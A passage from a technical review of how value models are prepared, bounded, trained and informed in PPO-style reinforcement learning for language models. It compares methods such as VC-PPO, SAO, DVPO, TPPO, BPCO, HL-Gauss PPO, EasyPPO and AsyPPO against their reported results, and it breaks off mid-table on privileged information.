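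Their remedy is value pretraining. A frozen actor continuously writes responses, and the value model learns to predict the observed rewards until its loss and explained variance level off. The resulting weights initialize the value model for the real run. During pretraining, the loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast drop as the output adjusting to the range of the rewards, and the slower decline as the model learning which tokens help. A brief warm-up would cover only the first stage.

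With value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed. The amount of pretraining also mattered, as these scores after 100 steps of reinforcement learning show. (GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.)

| Pretraining steps | AIME, one attempt | AIME, any of 32 attempts | GPQA, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6% | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| 100 | 30.1% | 63.3% | 48.5% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 63.6% | 48.4% |

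Yuan and colleagues suggest that the value model overfits beyond 100 steps. But the drop from 30.1% to 25.1% may be noise, because the other two columns hardly change between 100 and 150 steps.

The recovery in response length and the gain from increasing pretraining from 50 to 100 steps are better evidence for the effect of pretraining than the rise from 5.6% to 29.4% in the main ablation. That rise doesn't isolate the effect, because λ probably changed too and no run used decoupled GAE without pretraining.

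### A value model carried over from another run

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) prepares its value model more loosely and at a much larger scale. T1 is an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a Linux terminal, sometimes over more than 300 turns. The underlying model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters are active for any one token. The value model is a second full-size copy of this model with a scalar output. The two networks take turns on the same hardware. At each step, the value model makes the predictions that the actor's update will use, then trains, and then the actor trains.

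T1 makes only one attempt at each task per step, so the value model has to supply the baseline that a group mean would otherwise provide. T1 first ran ordinary actor-critic training for one pass over 14,601 tasks, then kept the value model and discarded the actor. The main run loaded the value model's weights and needed only two rounds of responses for recalibration.

Explained variance in the main run never went below zero and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run whose value model had no warm-up, explained variance started at −33.6, so the variance of the prediction errors was almost 35 times that of the rewards. It was negative at 30 of that run's 58 logged steps. The figures for both runs use $\lambda = 1$, so bootstrapped targets didn't inflate them.

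The comparison still overstates the benefit of the warm-up, because the runs also differed in their tasks, starting actors and rewards. In the run without warm-up, the reward was 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise. In the main run, it was the number of automatic checks passed, divided by 20. Tasks in the main run had from a few checks to about 35, so a value model could explain much of the variation in reward just by recognizing which tasks had many. Even so, the carried-over model worked from the first update with an actor and a reward it had not been trained on. At least some of what a value model learns seems to transfer, and matching it exactly to the starting actor, as in VC-PPO, may not always be necessary.

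### Keeping up with a changing actor

However good the starting weights are, the actor's updates make them out of date. Suppose the value model correctly predicts 0.3 for a certain prefix, and the actor then improves until it succeeds from there 60% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$ the stale prediction doesn't bias the actor's update, but it does add noise. The mean square of the advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \hat V)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p - \hat V)^2,$$

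which is 0.24 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.33 for a prediction of 0.3.

The simplest way to keep the value model up to date with the actor is to give it a higher learning rate, so that each gradient step moves its weights further. In preliminary T1 runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, increasing the value model's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the actor's raised explained variance from −39 to +0.11. A ratio of 30 shortened the warm-up further. Yang and colleagues argue that the value model can be trained with larger steps because it is fitting known targets, while the actor is searching for better behaviour. For the 122-billion-parameter model, they list learning rates of $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the value model and $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ for the actor, a ratio of 15, although the paper's introduction gives the ratio as 30.

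An explained variance of 0.11 is only slightly better than predicting a constant, and the actor's reward stayed flat across all the ratios that Yang and colleagues compared. They concluded that the tasks and the reward were limiting the actor. If nearly every hard task ends in a reward of 0, a value model can learn to predict those zeros without giving the actor any information about which attempts came closer to succeeding. They then changed the reward to count the checks that an attempt passed.

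### More updates and fewer trainable layers

The actor can also change while a response is being written. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, by Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), addresses this case with SAO, a method that generates responses and trains the actor at the same time. SAO uses one response per prompt and trains on each as soon as it is finished, so a long response may contain text from several versions of the actor. It excludes any token whose probability has changed too much since the token was generated. SAO also adds three measures for the value model.

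The first measure is to update the value model twice for every actor update, at five times the actor's learning rate. The second is to freeze the value model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and train its expert layers. In pilot runs, the value model's gradients were far larger than the actor's, and most of the excess came from the attention layers. Hou and colleagues suspect that these layers had already learned during pretraining to identify relevant tokens. The third measure is to use a much larger dataset for value pretraining.

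They tested the first two by removing one at a time from a 30-billion-parameter model that solves maths problems with the help of Python.

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One value update per batch | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| All value-model layers trained | 90.6% | 74.5% |

The second value update improved scores on both benchmarks, and explained variance was clearly higher with it after about 400 steps. The evidence for freezing attention is less consistent. Freezing raised the score by 6.7 points on AIME, which has 30 problems, and by 0.3 points on BeyondAIME. It also made the gradients smaller and smoother. The ablation tables don't cover the size of the pretraining dataset, so the only evidence for the third measure is the researchers' report that a cold start was a major bottleneck.

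SAO also changes how GAE treats tool output. An agent's record alternates between text the actor wrote and text the environment returned, such as the result of a Python program. The actor didn't choose the environment's tokens, so SAO skips them and connects the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

$$\delta = r_t + \gamma V(a_{i+1,\text{first}}) - V(a_{i,\text{last}}).$$

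Giving each turn a single value and advantage worked less well than giving each token its own. After 400 steps, AIME accuracy was 89.8% with per-token values, 87.3% when each turn used its last token's value, and 85.8% when each turn used the average of its tokens' values.

Hou and colleagues also trained a model on writing tasks and abruptly switched the rewarded style twice during the run. After each switch, reward recovered faster with SAO than with a baseline equal to the mean of the last 128 rewards, which still included rewards for the old style. This suggests that the value model adapts quickly, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment measured the actor's reward, not the accuracy of the value model's predictions.

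The three systems use quite different settings.

| System | Value model's learning rate, relative to the actor's | Preparation of the value model |
|---|---|---|
| VC-PPO (Yuan and colleagues) | 2 times | 100 steps on a frozen actor's responses |
| SAO (Hou and colleagues) | 5 times, with two updates per batch | Value pretraining, then a 10-step warm-up |
| T1 (Yang and colleagues) | 15 times | One epoch in another run, then two rounds of recalibration |

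### A bound on the tracking error

Theory gives some support for a faster value model, under strict conditions. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, study the actor and the value model as one system in which each affects the other. For actor weights $\theta$, let $w^\star(\theta)$ be the value-model weights that best predict that actor's rewards. The tracking error is the squared distance from the current weights to this moving target,

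$$\Delta_t = \|w_t - w^\star(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

Their main theorem bounds the average tracking error over $T$ updates, together with the average squared gradient of the actor's objective, which approaches zero as the actor settles. With constants left out, the bound on the tracking error has the form

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t<T}\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_t \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{1-\rho}\left[\frac{\Delta_0}{\beta T} + \beta\sigma^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{\beta^2}M + E\right],$$

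where $\eta$ is the actor's learning rate and $\beta$ is the value model's. The first term is the effect of a poor start, which fades sooner if $\beta$ is high. The second is noise in the value model's own updates, with variance $\sigma^2$, and it grows with $\beta$. The third is the lag behind the actor, where $M$ collects the terms that make the actor move. The last term, $E$, comes from training repeatedly on a finite batch that an older actor wrote. Raising $\beta$ therefore helps with the start and the lag, but only until the noise takes over.

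The number $\rho$ measures the feedback between the two models, and the theorem requires it to be below 1. When $\gamma = 1$ it scales as

$$\rho \propto \big(1 - \lambda^{H-1}\big)^2\,\frac{\eta^2}{\beta^2}$$

for a response of $H$ tokens. Doubling the value model's learning rate cuts $\rho$ to a quarter. The factor in brackets is the share of the first advantage's signal that comes from later predictions instead of the observed reward. It is almost 1 for a long response at $\lambda = 0.95$ and exactly 0 at $\lambda = 1$, where a lagging value model can't bias the actor.

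The theorem's assumptions exclude the large networks in this section. Su and colleagues assume that the value model can represent the true values exactly, that its loss is bowl-shaped around the best weights, and that those weights move smoothly as the actor changes. The value model must train on observed rewards, and the actor must stay close to the version that generated the batch. Every relevant action must keep some minimum probability, which is hard to meet when the actions are tens of thousands of possible tokens. The main theorem also requires a finite set of possible responses, while a variant instead requires a value model that stores a separate number for each state.

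Under these conditions, both averages fall at the rate $T^{-2/5}$ if $\eta$ shrinks as $T^{-3/5}$, $\beta$ shrinks as $T^{-2/5}$, batches grow, and the actor changes less and less per batch. Su and colleagues state that the result does not establish a universal ratio of 5 to 10 between the learning rates, and that training does not necessarily fail when $\rho$ exceeds 1. The theorem also assumes a fixed bound on the noise in the actor's updates, so it doesn't measure how much a value model reduces that noise, which is the value model's only benefit at $\lambda = 1$.

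### Training the value model once and freezing it

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes freezing the value model instead of updating it with the actor. Its method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), first trains one global value model on a fixed dataset of scored responses from several language models. To indicate which actor the frozen model is evaluating, DVPO adds samples of that actor's other answers to the model's input. It then uses the model's prediction after each token directly as that token's advantage.

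In ordinary training from human feedback, a reward model learns from a fixed set of judgements, and a value model then learns from the reward model's scores. The second stage adds no new judgements, so Huang and colleagues, in their argument for DVPO, call the two stages informationally equivalent to training a value model on the judgements directly. They add that a finished response gets the same reward whichever actor wrote it, which should let one value model work for many actors.

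The supporting lemma assumes that the values derived from the reward model and the values from the frozen model both lie within $\epsilon_Q$ of the current actor's true values $Q^\pi$. It shows that the two policy gradients then differ by an amount that shrinks to zero as $\epsilon_Q$ and the reward model's error do. The lemma is correct, but it assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the frozen model stays accurate as the actor changes. The true values depend on the actor, so a model that is accurate at the start of training may not stay within $\epsilon_Q$ as the actor improves. Unlike PPO's value model, the frozen model is also not updated on fresh responses, so it lacks information about how often the current actor succeeds from each prefix.

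Freezing the value model also does more harm in DVPO than it would in PPO at $\lambda = 1$, where a stale value model is just a poor baseline and the observed reward still determines the average direction of the actor's update. DVPO's update uses the frozen predictions in place of the observed reward, so their errors change what the actor learns to do, as a process reward model's errors would.

The results on chat benchmarks are nevertheless good. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where higher is better in every column.

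| Method | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.90 | 20.6 | 34.38 |
| GRPO | 7.53 | 34.1 | 35.17 |
| PPO | 7.55 | 36.3 | 34.98 |
| DVPO | 7.72 | 39.2 | 42.59 |

DVPO and PPO scored almost the same on Arena-Hard, 11.8 and 11.7, when trained from the 8-billion-parameter base model. DVPO used 30–40% less GPU memory and took 30–45% less time to train, because it trains only the actor during reinforcement learning.

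Huang and colleagues also report that the frozen model was more accurate than PPO's value model on held-out preference data (68.1% versus 60.6% with Llama 3 8B). The frozen model had an advantage on this test because it was trained on the same kind of data, drawn from many language models, whereas PPO's value model was trained to predict rewards for its own actor's responses. A fairer test of how well each model tracks the actor would compare its predictions with the actor's success rate late in training.

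The experiments use a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and chat tasks, where the actor may not change much. An actor that goes from solving a fifth of its maths problems to solving most of them would be a harder case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when conditions change a lot, and suggest periodically refreshing the value model with new preference data.

### Modelling how value changes within a response

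*TPPO* (tracking-value PPO) uses "tracking" in another sense, to refer to how value changes from one token to the next within a response, which standard value models predict poorly. In the paper's experiments, PPO's value model correctly predicted the direction of change between neighbouring checkpoints in a response 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

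The method rests on Bayes' rule. For a fixed actor and a reward of 1 or 0, each new token is a piece of evidence about whether the response will succeed. Expressed as log-odds, $\operatorname{logit} V = \log\frac{V}{1-V}$, the evidence simply adds up:

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

Suppose the value is 0.5, so the log-odds are 0. A token that is three times as likely in successful completions as in failed ones adds $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, which raises the value to 0.75. If the next token is nine times as likely in failed completions, it subtracts $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, and the value falls to 0.25.

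TPPO builds this sum into the value model. The network outputs one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at each position, and the prediction is the running total, converted back to a probability by the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$\hat V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big).$$

The training labels are still the final outcomes. Each number contributes to every later prediction, so it receives a training signal from all of them. However, the learned numbers are not guaranteed to equal the true log-ratios. Those ratios are also defined for one fixed actor, so TPPO still has to retrain as the actor changes.

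With the actor frozen, the running total reached 52.7% directional accuracy, compared with 50.7% for a standard value model trained on the same loss. This gain is small, but TPPO's lead over PPO in directional accuracy grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 points during training. The improvement in the actor was large. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was 41.6% with TPPO and 34.6% with PPO for a 4-billion-parameter base model, and 45.9% with TPPO and 37.5% with PPO for an 8-billion-parameter one.

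The paper also reports that the signs of TPPO's advantages agreed with a sampled reference 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's did. Much of this gain may come from the sigmoid alone, because it keeps predictions strictly between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - \hat V$, so any prediction in that range gives a correct answer a positive advantage and a wrong answer a negative one. PPO's unrestricted output can go above 1 or below 0 and reverse the sign.

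Ablations tested the running total and the loss separately. A standard value model with a sigmoid output and cross-entropy loss, which is designed for probabilities, performed better than ordinary PPO but worse than full TPPO. The version that trained the running total with squared error deteriorated early and ended well below the others, so the method depends on both the running total and the loss.

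## Which outputs, losses and training data keep a value model stable?

The usual value model ends in a single linear output, and developers train it by squared error against a target $\hat R_t$:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat R_t)^2\big].$$

The prediction that minimizes this loss is the average of the targets, so when the targets are observed rewards, the minimum is the true value. The network approaches it in noisy steps, though, and some developers limit how far one batch can move a prediction. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the common form of this limit, called value clipping:

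$$V_t^{\text{clip}} = \mathrm{clip}\big(V_\phi(s_t),\, V_t^{\text{old}} - \varepsilon_v,\, V_t^{\text{old}} + \varepsilon_v\big), \qquad L^{\text{clip}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max\big((V_\phi(s_t) - \hat R_t)^2,\ (V_t^{\text{clip}} - \hat R_t)^2\big)\Big].$$

With an old prediction of 0.4, a label of 0 and $\varepsilon_v = 0.2$, the loss uses the clipped error once the prediction falls below 0.2, because it is larger than the unclipped error. The clipped error no longer depends on the weights, so the gradient vanishes. If the prediction rises above 0.6, the unclipped error is larger and the gradient still pulls the prediction back. Many implementations leave value clipping out. Clipping only limits how fast a prediction changes, so over many batches the prediction can still drift anywhere, including outside the range of possible rewards.

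### How a value error becomes an advantage error

At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - V$, so any error in the prediction $V$ shifts the advantage by the same amount. Suppose the actor succeeds from some prefix one time in ten, but the value model predicts 0.4. A failure then gets an advantage of −0.4 instead of −0.1, and a success gets +0.6 instead of +0.9.

Like any baseline error, this error adds noise but no bias. It doubles the mean square of the advantage, from 0.09 to 0.18. A long prefix usually appears only once in training. This one has a 90% chance of failing, in which case the update will push down the probability of its tokens four times as strongly as it should.

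### Bounded predictions

Qi and colleagues call their recipe BPCO. It keeps squared error and changes the output. If $z$ is the linear output and rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the prediction is the midpoint of that range plus a scaled arctangent of $z$:

$$V_\phi(s_t) = \frac{R_{\min} + R_{\max}}{2} + \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\pi}\,\arctan z.$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, an output of 0 becomes a prediction of 0.5, an output of 1 becomes 0.75, and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. The prediction always stays between 0 and 1, as an average of these rewards must.

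In the small test described earlier, with λ at 0.99, the plain linear output produced values well outside 0 to 1 and training was unstable. With the bound, training reward approached 1. Qi and colleagues then repeated the ablation on about 40,300 maths problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. Removing the bound slowed the rise in reward and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, so the benefit isn't limited to the small dataset. The method needs a known reward range, which some tasks don't have.

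### Why BPCO stops normalizing advantages

Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch before updating the actor:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \bar A}{\sigma_A},$$

where $\bar A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the batch's mean and standard deviation. BPCO drops this step. As an actor gets close to solving everything, its advantages should shrink and its updates should fade out. Dividing by $\sigma_A$ prevents that. If the actor solves half its problems and the predictions are exact, $\sigma_A$ is 0.5 and the division doubles every advantage. At 99% it multiplies them by 10, and at 99.9% by about 32. Whatever estimation noise remains grows with them.

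Qi and colleagues also object to subtracting the mean, because it makes a positive advantage negative when that advantage is below the batch mean. Subtracting the mean would remove the error exactly if every prediction in a batch were too high by the same amount (in the example above, +0.6 and −0.4 would go back to +0.9 and −0.1), but real errors differ from prompt to prompt, and one number per batch can't correct them all.

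The evidence for this change is weaker than the evidence for the bound. On the small dataset, training reward was about the same with and without normalization, while AIME accuracy was better without it. On the larger dataset the gain was modest, which Qi and colleagues attribute to training that hadn't converged. That fits their explanation, since the amplification should only matter near the optimum, but it also means the larger experiment barely tests that explanation.

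Qi and colleagues also tested the two changes together at a larger scale, on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They compared BPCO with a baseline that had the same Monte Carlo targets and length-adaptive λ, but an unbounded output and normalized advantages. The baseline's AIME accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and BPCO reached a substantially higher score.

### Predicting a distribution over bins

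*Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the value model's output and loss. Its method, HL-Gauss PPO, divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins, each about 0.012 wide. The value model assigns a probability $p_i$ to each bin, and the prediction passed to PPO is the mean, $\hat V = \sum_i p_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the centre of bin $i$. The actor's update does not change.

To train this output, the program turns each reward $y$ into a target distribution. It centres a normal curve on $y$ and gives each bin the share of the curve that falls inside it:

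$$q_i(y) \propto \Phi\left(\frac{z_i + \Delta/2 - y}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{z_i - \Delta/2 - y}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\Delta$ is the bin width, and $\sigma$ is 0.009, or three quarters of a bin. For a reward of 1, about 49% of the target falls in the bin that contains 1, 26% in the bin above and 20% in the bin below. The margins beyond 0 and 1 keep the edge of the range from cutting the curve in half. The loss is cross-entropy, $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$.

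With $\lambda = 1$ and rewards of 0 and 1, HL-Gauss has only two possible targets, a bump near 0 and a bump near 1. The best output mixes the two in proportion to the chance of success, so its mean equals that chance. With unlimited data and perfect training, HL-Gauss and squared error would therefore give the same prediction. *Start Classifying* accepts this and argues that the benefit comes from easier optimization. For a single training example, squared error can only push the network's last hidden vector along the output weights $w$, while a categorical output can combine many directions. The smoothing also keeps the targets away from probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, where the loss surface becomes nearly flat. The paper treats both as plausible contributors, not as a full explanation.

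The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several value models and tested each resulting actor on five competition maths benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem. The controls test parts of the method separately. The two-bin model predicts only success or failure. The one-hot model puts the whole target in one of 101 bins. The two-hot model splits the target between the two nearest bins so that the target's mean equals the reward.

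| Value model | Average accuracy (avg@256) | Solved at least once (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| Two-bin | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| One-hot | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| Two-hot | 17.55% | 45.00% |
| HL-Gauss | 18.74% | 48.06% |

All the classifiers raise the share of problems solved at least once, but the two-bin and one-hot versions don't improve average accuracy. Pass@256 was 40.74% before reinforcement learning, so after PPO with squared error the model no longer solved some problems that it had occasionally solved before. *Start Classifying* connects this to overestimated values. When the value model predicts too high a value for a hard problem, a rare success gets too little credit.

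In the table, average accuracy differs by 2.7 points between the two-hot and one-hot targets, nearly as much as the gain of HL-Gauss over squared error. This is hard to explain because the two targets are almost the same. With these bins, rewards of 0 and 1 both fall very near a bin's centre, so the two-hot target puts about 92% of its weight in a single bin. Either a very small amount of smoothing matters a great deal, or results vary by a couple of points from run to run. The same doubt applies to the smoothing width $\sigma$. Widening it from 0.009 to 0.012 cut average accuracy from 18.74% to 17.00%, but most of the drop came from one 30-problem benchmark.

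HL-Gauss also raised average accuracy in other experiments, from 15.33% to 17.18% with Qwen3-4B-Base, from 37.45% to 39.15% on maths with a code tool, and from 44.91% to 47.13% on Search-R1, where the actor answers questions using a search engine. The extra outputs add about 0.006% to the size of a 7-billion-parameter model and do not noticeably increase training time.

### Are the predictions better calibrated?

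*Start Classifying* compares value predictions for 7,680 prefixes of AIME 2024 solutions with the results of 256 continuations from each prefix. Compared with squared error, HL-Gauss lowered the Brier score by 19.4%, to 0.164, the expected calibration error by 18.4%, to 0.213, and the largest calibration gap in any bin by 27.9%, to 0.302. The Brier score improved most on prefixes whose continuations succeed less than half the time, falling from 0.296 to 0.121. HL-Gauss is still far from well calibrated, with an average calibration gap of 0.21.

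*Start Classifying* gives equal weight to another measure, the ratio of the average advantage size for wrong answers to that for correct ones. With squared error, this ratio rose from 0.13 at step 30 to 2.63 at step 300, while with HL-Gauss it rose from 0.34 to 1.02. The paper treats a ratio near 1 as healthy, but a value model that always predicted 0.5 would have a ratio of exactly 1. If predictions are right on average, the ratio equals the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so 1 is ideal only when the actor is right half the time.

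In the same measurements, the squared-error model's predictions at step 300 averaged 0.77 on correct responses and 0.60 on wrong ones, while HL-Gauss's averaged 0.54 and 0.47. The squared-error predictions were too high overall but separated the two groups more. HL-Gauss seems to have made the overall level of the predictions more accurate, but these averages don't show that it got better at distinguishing correct responses from wrong ones.

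The paper adds that batch normalization of advantages can't remove the asymmetry. That is true of dividing by the standard deviation, but subtracting the batch mean changes the ratio to the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones, whatever the value model predicts. Normalization still can't correct errors that differ between prefixes.

### Why filtering both models changes the objective

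None of the changes so far affect the training data. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) starts with that data, in particular responses that hit the length limit. A truncated response usually gets a low reward even if its reasoning was sound, so many developers exclude such responses from training, which is called overlong filtering. GRPO trains only an actor, so the filter applies only to the actor's data. PPO also trains a value model, and it seems natural to filter the data for both.

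Doing so changes what the actor optimizes. Let $C$ be the event that a response finishes within the limit. A value model that sees only finished responses learns $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, the average reward among them. Treating each response as a single action, Zhou and colleagues show that the filtered update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid C])\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \,\big|\, C\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C].$$

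The right-hand side is the gradient of the reward *given that the response finishes*, and nothing in it encourages finishing. If the value model learns from all responses, so that it predicts $\mathbb{E}[R]$, and only the actor's data is filtered, the update gains a second term:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(C).$$

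When finished responses earn more than average, this term makes finishing more likely.

For example, suppose an actor finishes half its responses. Finished responses earn 0.6 on average and truncated ones earn 0, so the average over all responses is 0.3. If truncated responses are removed from both models' training data, the advantages of the finished responses average zero. If they are removed only from the actor's data, those advantages average +0.3, and the update makes finished responses more likely as a group. If the actor then changes so that it finishes only one response in ten and earns an average of 0.8 on those, the filtered objective rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but the average over all responses falls from 0.3 to 0.08.

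The earlier proof that a baseline has no effect on the average gradient relies on summing over everything the actor might write. Filtering removes part of that sum, so the proof no longer applies and the baseline can matter this much.

Zhou and colleagues saw the predicted failure when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 open-ended coding problems with continuous scores. With both models filtered, reward among finished responses rose, but almost every response eventually reached the 32,768-token limit. With no filtering, reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the actor worked best, though reward still dropped sharply near step 160. On maths problems, filtering only the actor did no better than no filtering, and that run later collapsed. The derivation also ignores the separate values that PPO assigns to each token, and the exact identity need not hold for them.

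### Weighting prompts by their noise

Keeping truncated responses makes the value model's labels noisier, and some prompts are much noisier than others. For a linear output on features $h$, the average squared size of the loss gradient (up to a constant) is

$$\|h\|^2\Big[\big(V - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)\Big].$$

The first term shrinks as the value model improves, but the second doesn't. So late in training, the prompts with the most variable rewards produce the largest gradients, even if the predictions for them are already correct. Zhou and colleagues divide each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, which they estimate from the 16 or 32 responses in its group. They set a minimum for the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. For rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of 16, a prompt the actor solves half the time gets a relative weight of 1,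 a prompt with one success in 16 gets about 2, and a prompt with no successes gets 4.

This resembles the division by the standard deviation that Dr. GRPO removed from GRPO, which changes how much each prompt counts in the actor's objective. Here the weighting applies to the value model's loss, where it changes how training approaches each prompt's best prediction but not what that prediction is.

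Finally, EasyPPO splits each batch into four mini-batches for the value model. Optimizers usually shrink any gradient above a set size, so a single extreme response shrinks the gradient for its whole mini-batch. Smaller mini-batches limit this effect to fewer responses but make each step noisier. On the coding task, training with four mini-batches was steady with noise weighting, but collapsed and did not recover without it.

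These are the best validation scores from each run. PPO, HL-Gauss PPO and VAPO used no filtering.

| Method | Coding | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, actor-only filtering | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO beats the next best method by 0.9 to 1.5 points, but each figure comes from one run, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. Its stability is better supported, since every other method collapsed on at least one task and EasyPPO collapsed on none. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with three initializations, EasyPPO never collapsed, while PPO with actor-only filtering collapsed in two of the three runs.

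### Two small value models instead of one large one

A value model as large as the actor takes a lot of compute and memory to train. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) introduces AsyPPO, which replaces it with two small value models and averages their predictions. Averaging only helps if the two models make different mistakes. In older reinforcement learning, random starting weights ensured that they did. But two copies of the same pretrained language model, trained on the same responses, made almost identical predictions, so averaging them added little.

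AsyPPO therefore trains the two models on different data. It divides the responses to each prompt between them, so with 32 responses each model trains on 16, although the paper's abstract describes separate sets of prompts. Both models still train on every problem. Liu and colleagues rejected a random split of the whole dataset because the models might then diverge as a result of training on different kinds of problem.

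Liu and colleagues also use the gap between the two predictions in two other ways. They set the advantage to zero for the 20% of tokens where the models agree most closely, because they assume there is little left to learn there. They assume the 20% where the models disagree most have little to do with the outcome, so they exclude those tokens from the entropy bonus, a term in the actor's objective that rewards varied choices. Many of the excluded tokens were adverbs and interjections.

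With a 4-billion-parameter actor and each batch reused four times, dropping the advantages where the models agreed added about 6 points. Applying the entropy bonus to only some tokens, rather than all of them, added about 7. Excluding 40% of tokens from the bonus did no harm with this actor, but excluding more than 20% made an 8-billion-parameter actor collapse into repeating a few choices.

Liu and colleagues report gains over ordinary PPO of more than 6% for the 4-billion-parameter actor and about 3% for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter actors. Peak memory fell by about 20%, and each step took around 20 seconds less. One 1.7-billion-parameter value model couldn't reliably guide the 14-billion-parameter actor, but two could. Using larger value models continued to help, but adding a third or fourth did not. The experiments all used Qwen3 models trained on 5,000 maths problems with 8,000-token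 responses, and they list more random seeds as future work.

Agreement between the models is also an imperfect sign that they are right, because both start from the same weights and can share a mistake. Learning would be most useful on tokens where both are confidently wrong.

### Is squared error at fault?

*Start Classifying* replaces squared error, while Qi and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues keep it and change the output range or the weights. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* argues against applying the loss at every token because this causes the penalty on variation described earlier and adds up nearly identical gradients from neighbouring tokens. Its method, SP³O, trains the value model on only three well-separated positions per response. With SP³O, the error in how values vary within a response fell by 36% at a point 30% of the way through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%.

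Switching to cross-entropy wouldn't remove that penalty, because for a given average prediction, cross-entropy is also lowest when all the predictions in a response are equal. The frozen-actor test in *TPPO* is consistent with this. Training the standard value model with squared error instead of cross-entropy changed directional accuracy only from 50.7% to 50.5%, well within the margin of error.

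Researchers also disagree about whether overestimation is a major problem. In *Start Classifying*, squared error gave values that were much too high on prefixes likely to fail. Liu and colleagues found that averaging their two models' predictions worked better than taking the lower one, and concluded that overestimation isn't a major problem. Their test is indirect, because when both predictions are too high, the lower one is too.

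The two sets of results on HL-Gauss conflict less than they appear to. Both show a gain of 2 to 3 points on Search-R1. On AIME 2024, *Start Classifying* reports a gain of 0.9 points and Zhou and colleagues report a loss of 0.9, but differences that small could be due to chance. HL-Gauss failed most clearly on the coding task, where it scored below plain PPO and its explained variance approached 1 only after the actor had collapsed. That task's rewards are continuous, unlike the maths rewards used for most of the original results.

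None of these experiments compares HL-Gauss with a squared-error model whose output is bounded. The squared-error baseline in *Start Classifying* has an unrestricted linear output, so switching to HL-Gauss changes both the output range and the loss. BPCO improved on the same kind of baseline while still using squared error.

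## What information should a value model be given?

In standard PPO, the value model receives the same text as the actor, which is the prompt and the response so far. The algorithm doesn't require this. Developers discard the value model when training ends, so it can use facts that the finished actor won't have, such as the reference answer to a maths problem. Researchers call such facts privileged information.

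The idea is older than language models. Venkatraman and colleagues credit work on simulated robots in which the value model received the simulator's full state while the actor received only images. Qi and colleagues cite StarCraft systems that gave the value model hidden parts of the game during training.

### Which information leaves the update unbiased

Write $z_t$ for the extra information available at token $t$. The value model now estimates

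$$V^\pi(s_t, z_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t, z_t],$$

and at $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - V(s_t, z_t)$. The earlier proof that a baseline adds no bias works only if the baseline doesn't depend on the current token, and extra information can bring that dependence back in. Venkatraman and colleagues give a sufficient condition for avoiding this:

$$z_t \perp y_t \mid s_t.$$

This condition means that, given the prefix, $z_t$ provides no further information about which token the actor picks next. The actor samples each token with probabilities that depend only on the prefix, so information meets the condition if it was fixed before the token was sampled or produced without using that token, but not if it may depend on the token.

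| Information | Passes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer, proof sketch or correct code patch | Yes | It existed before the response |
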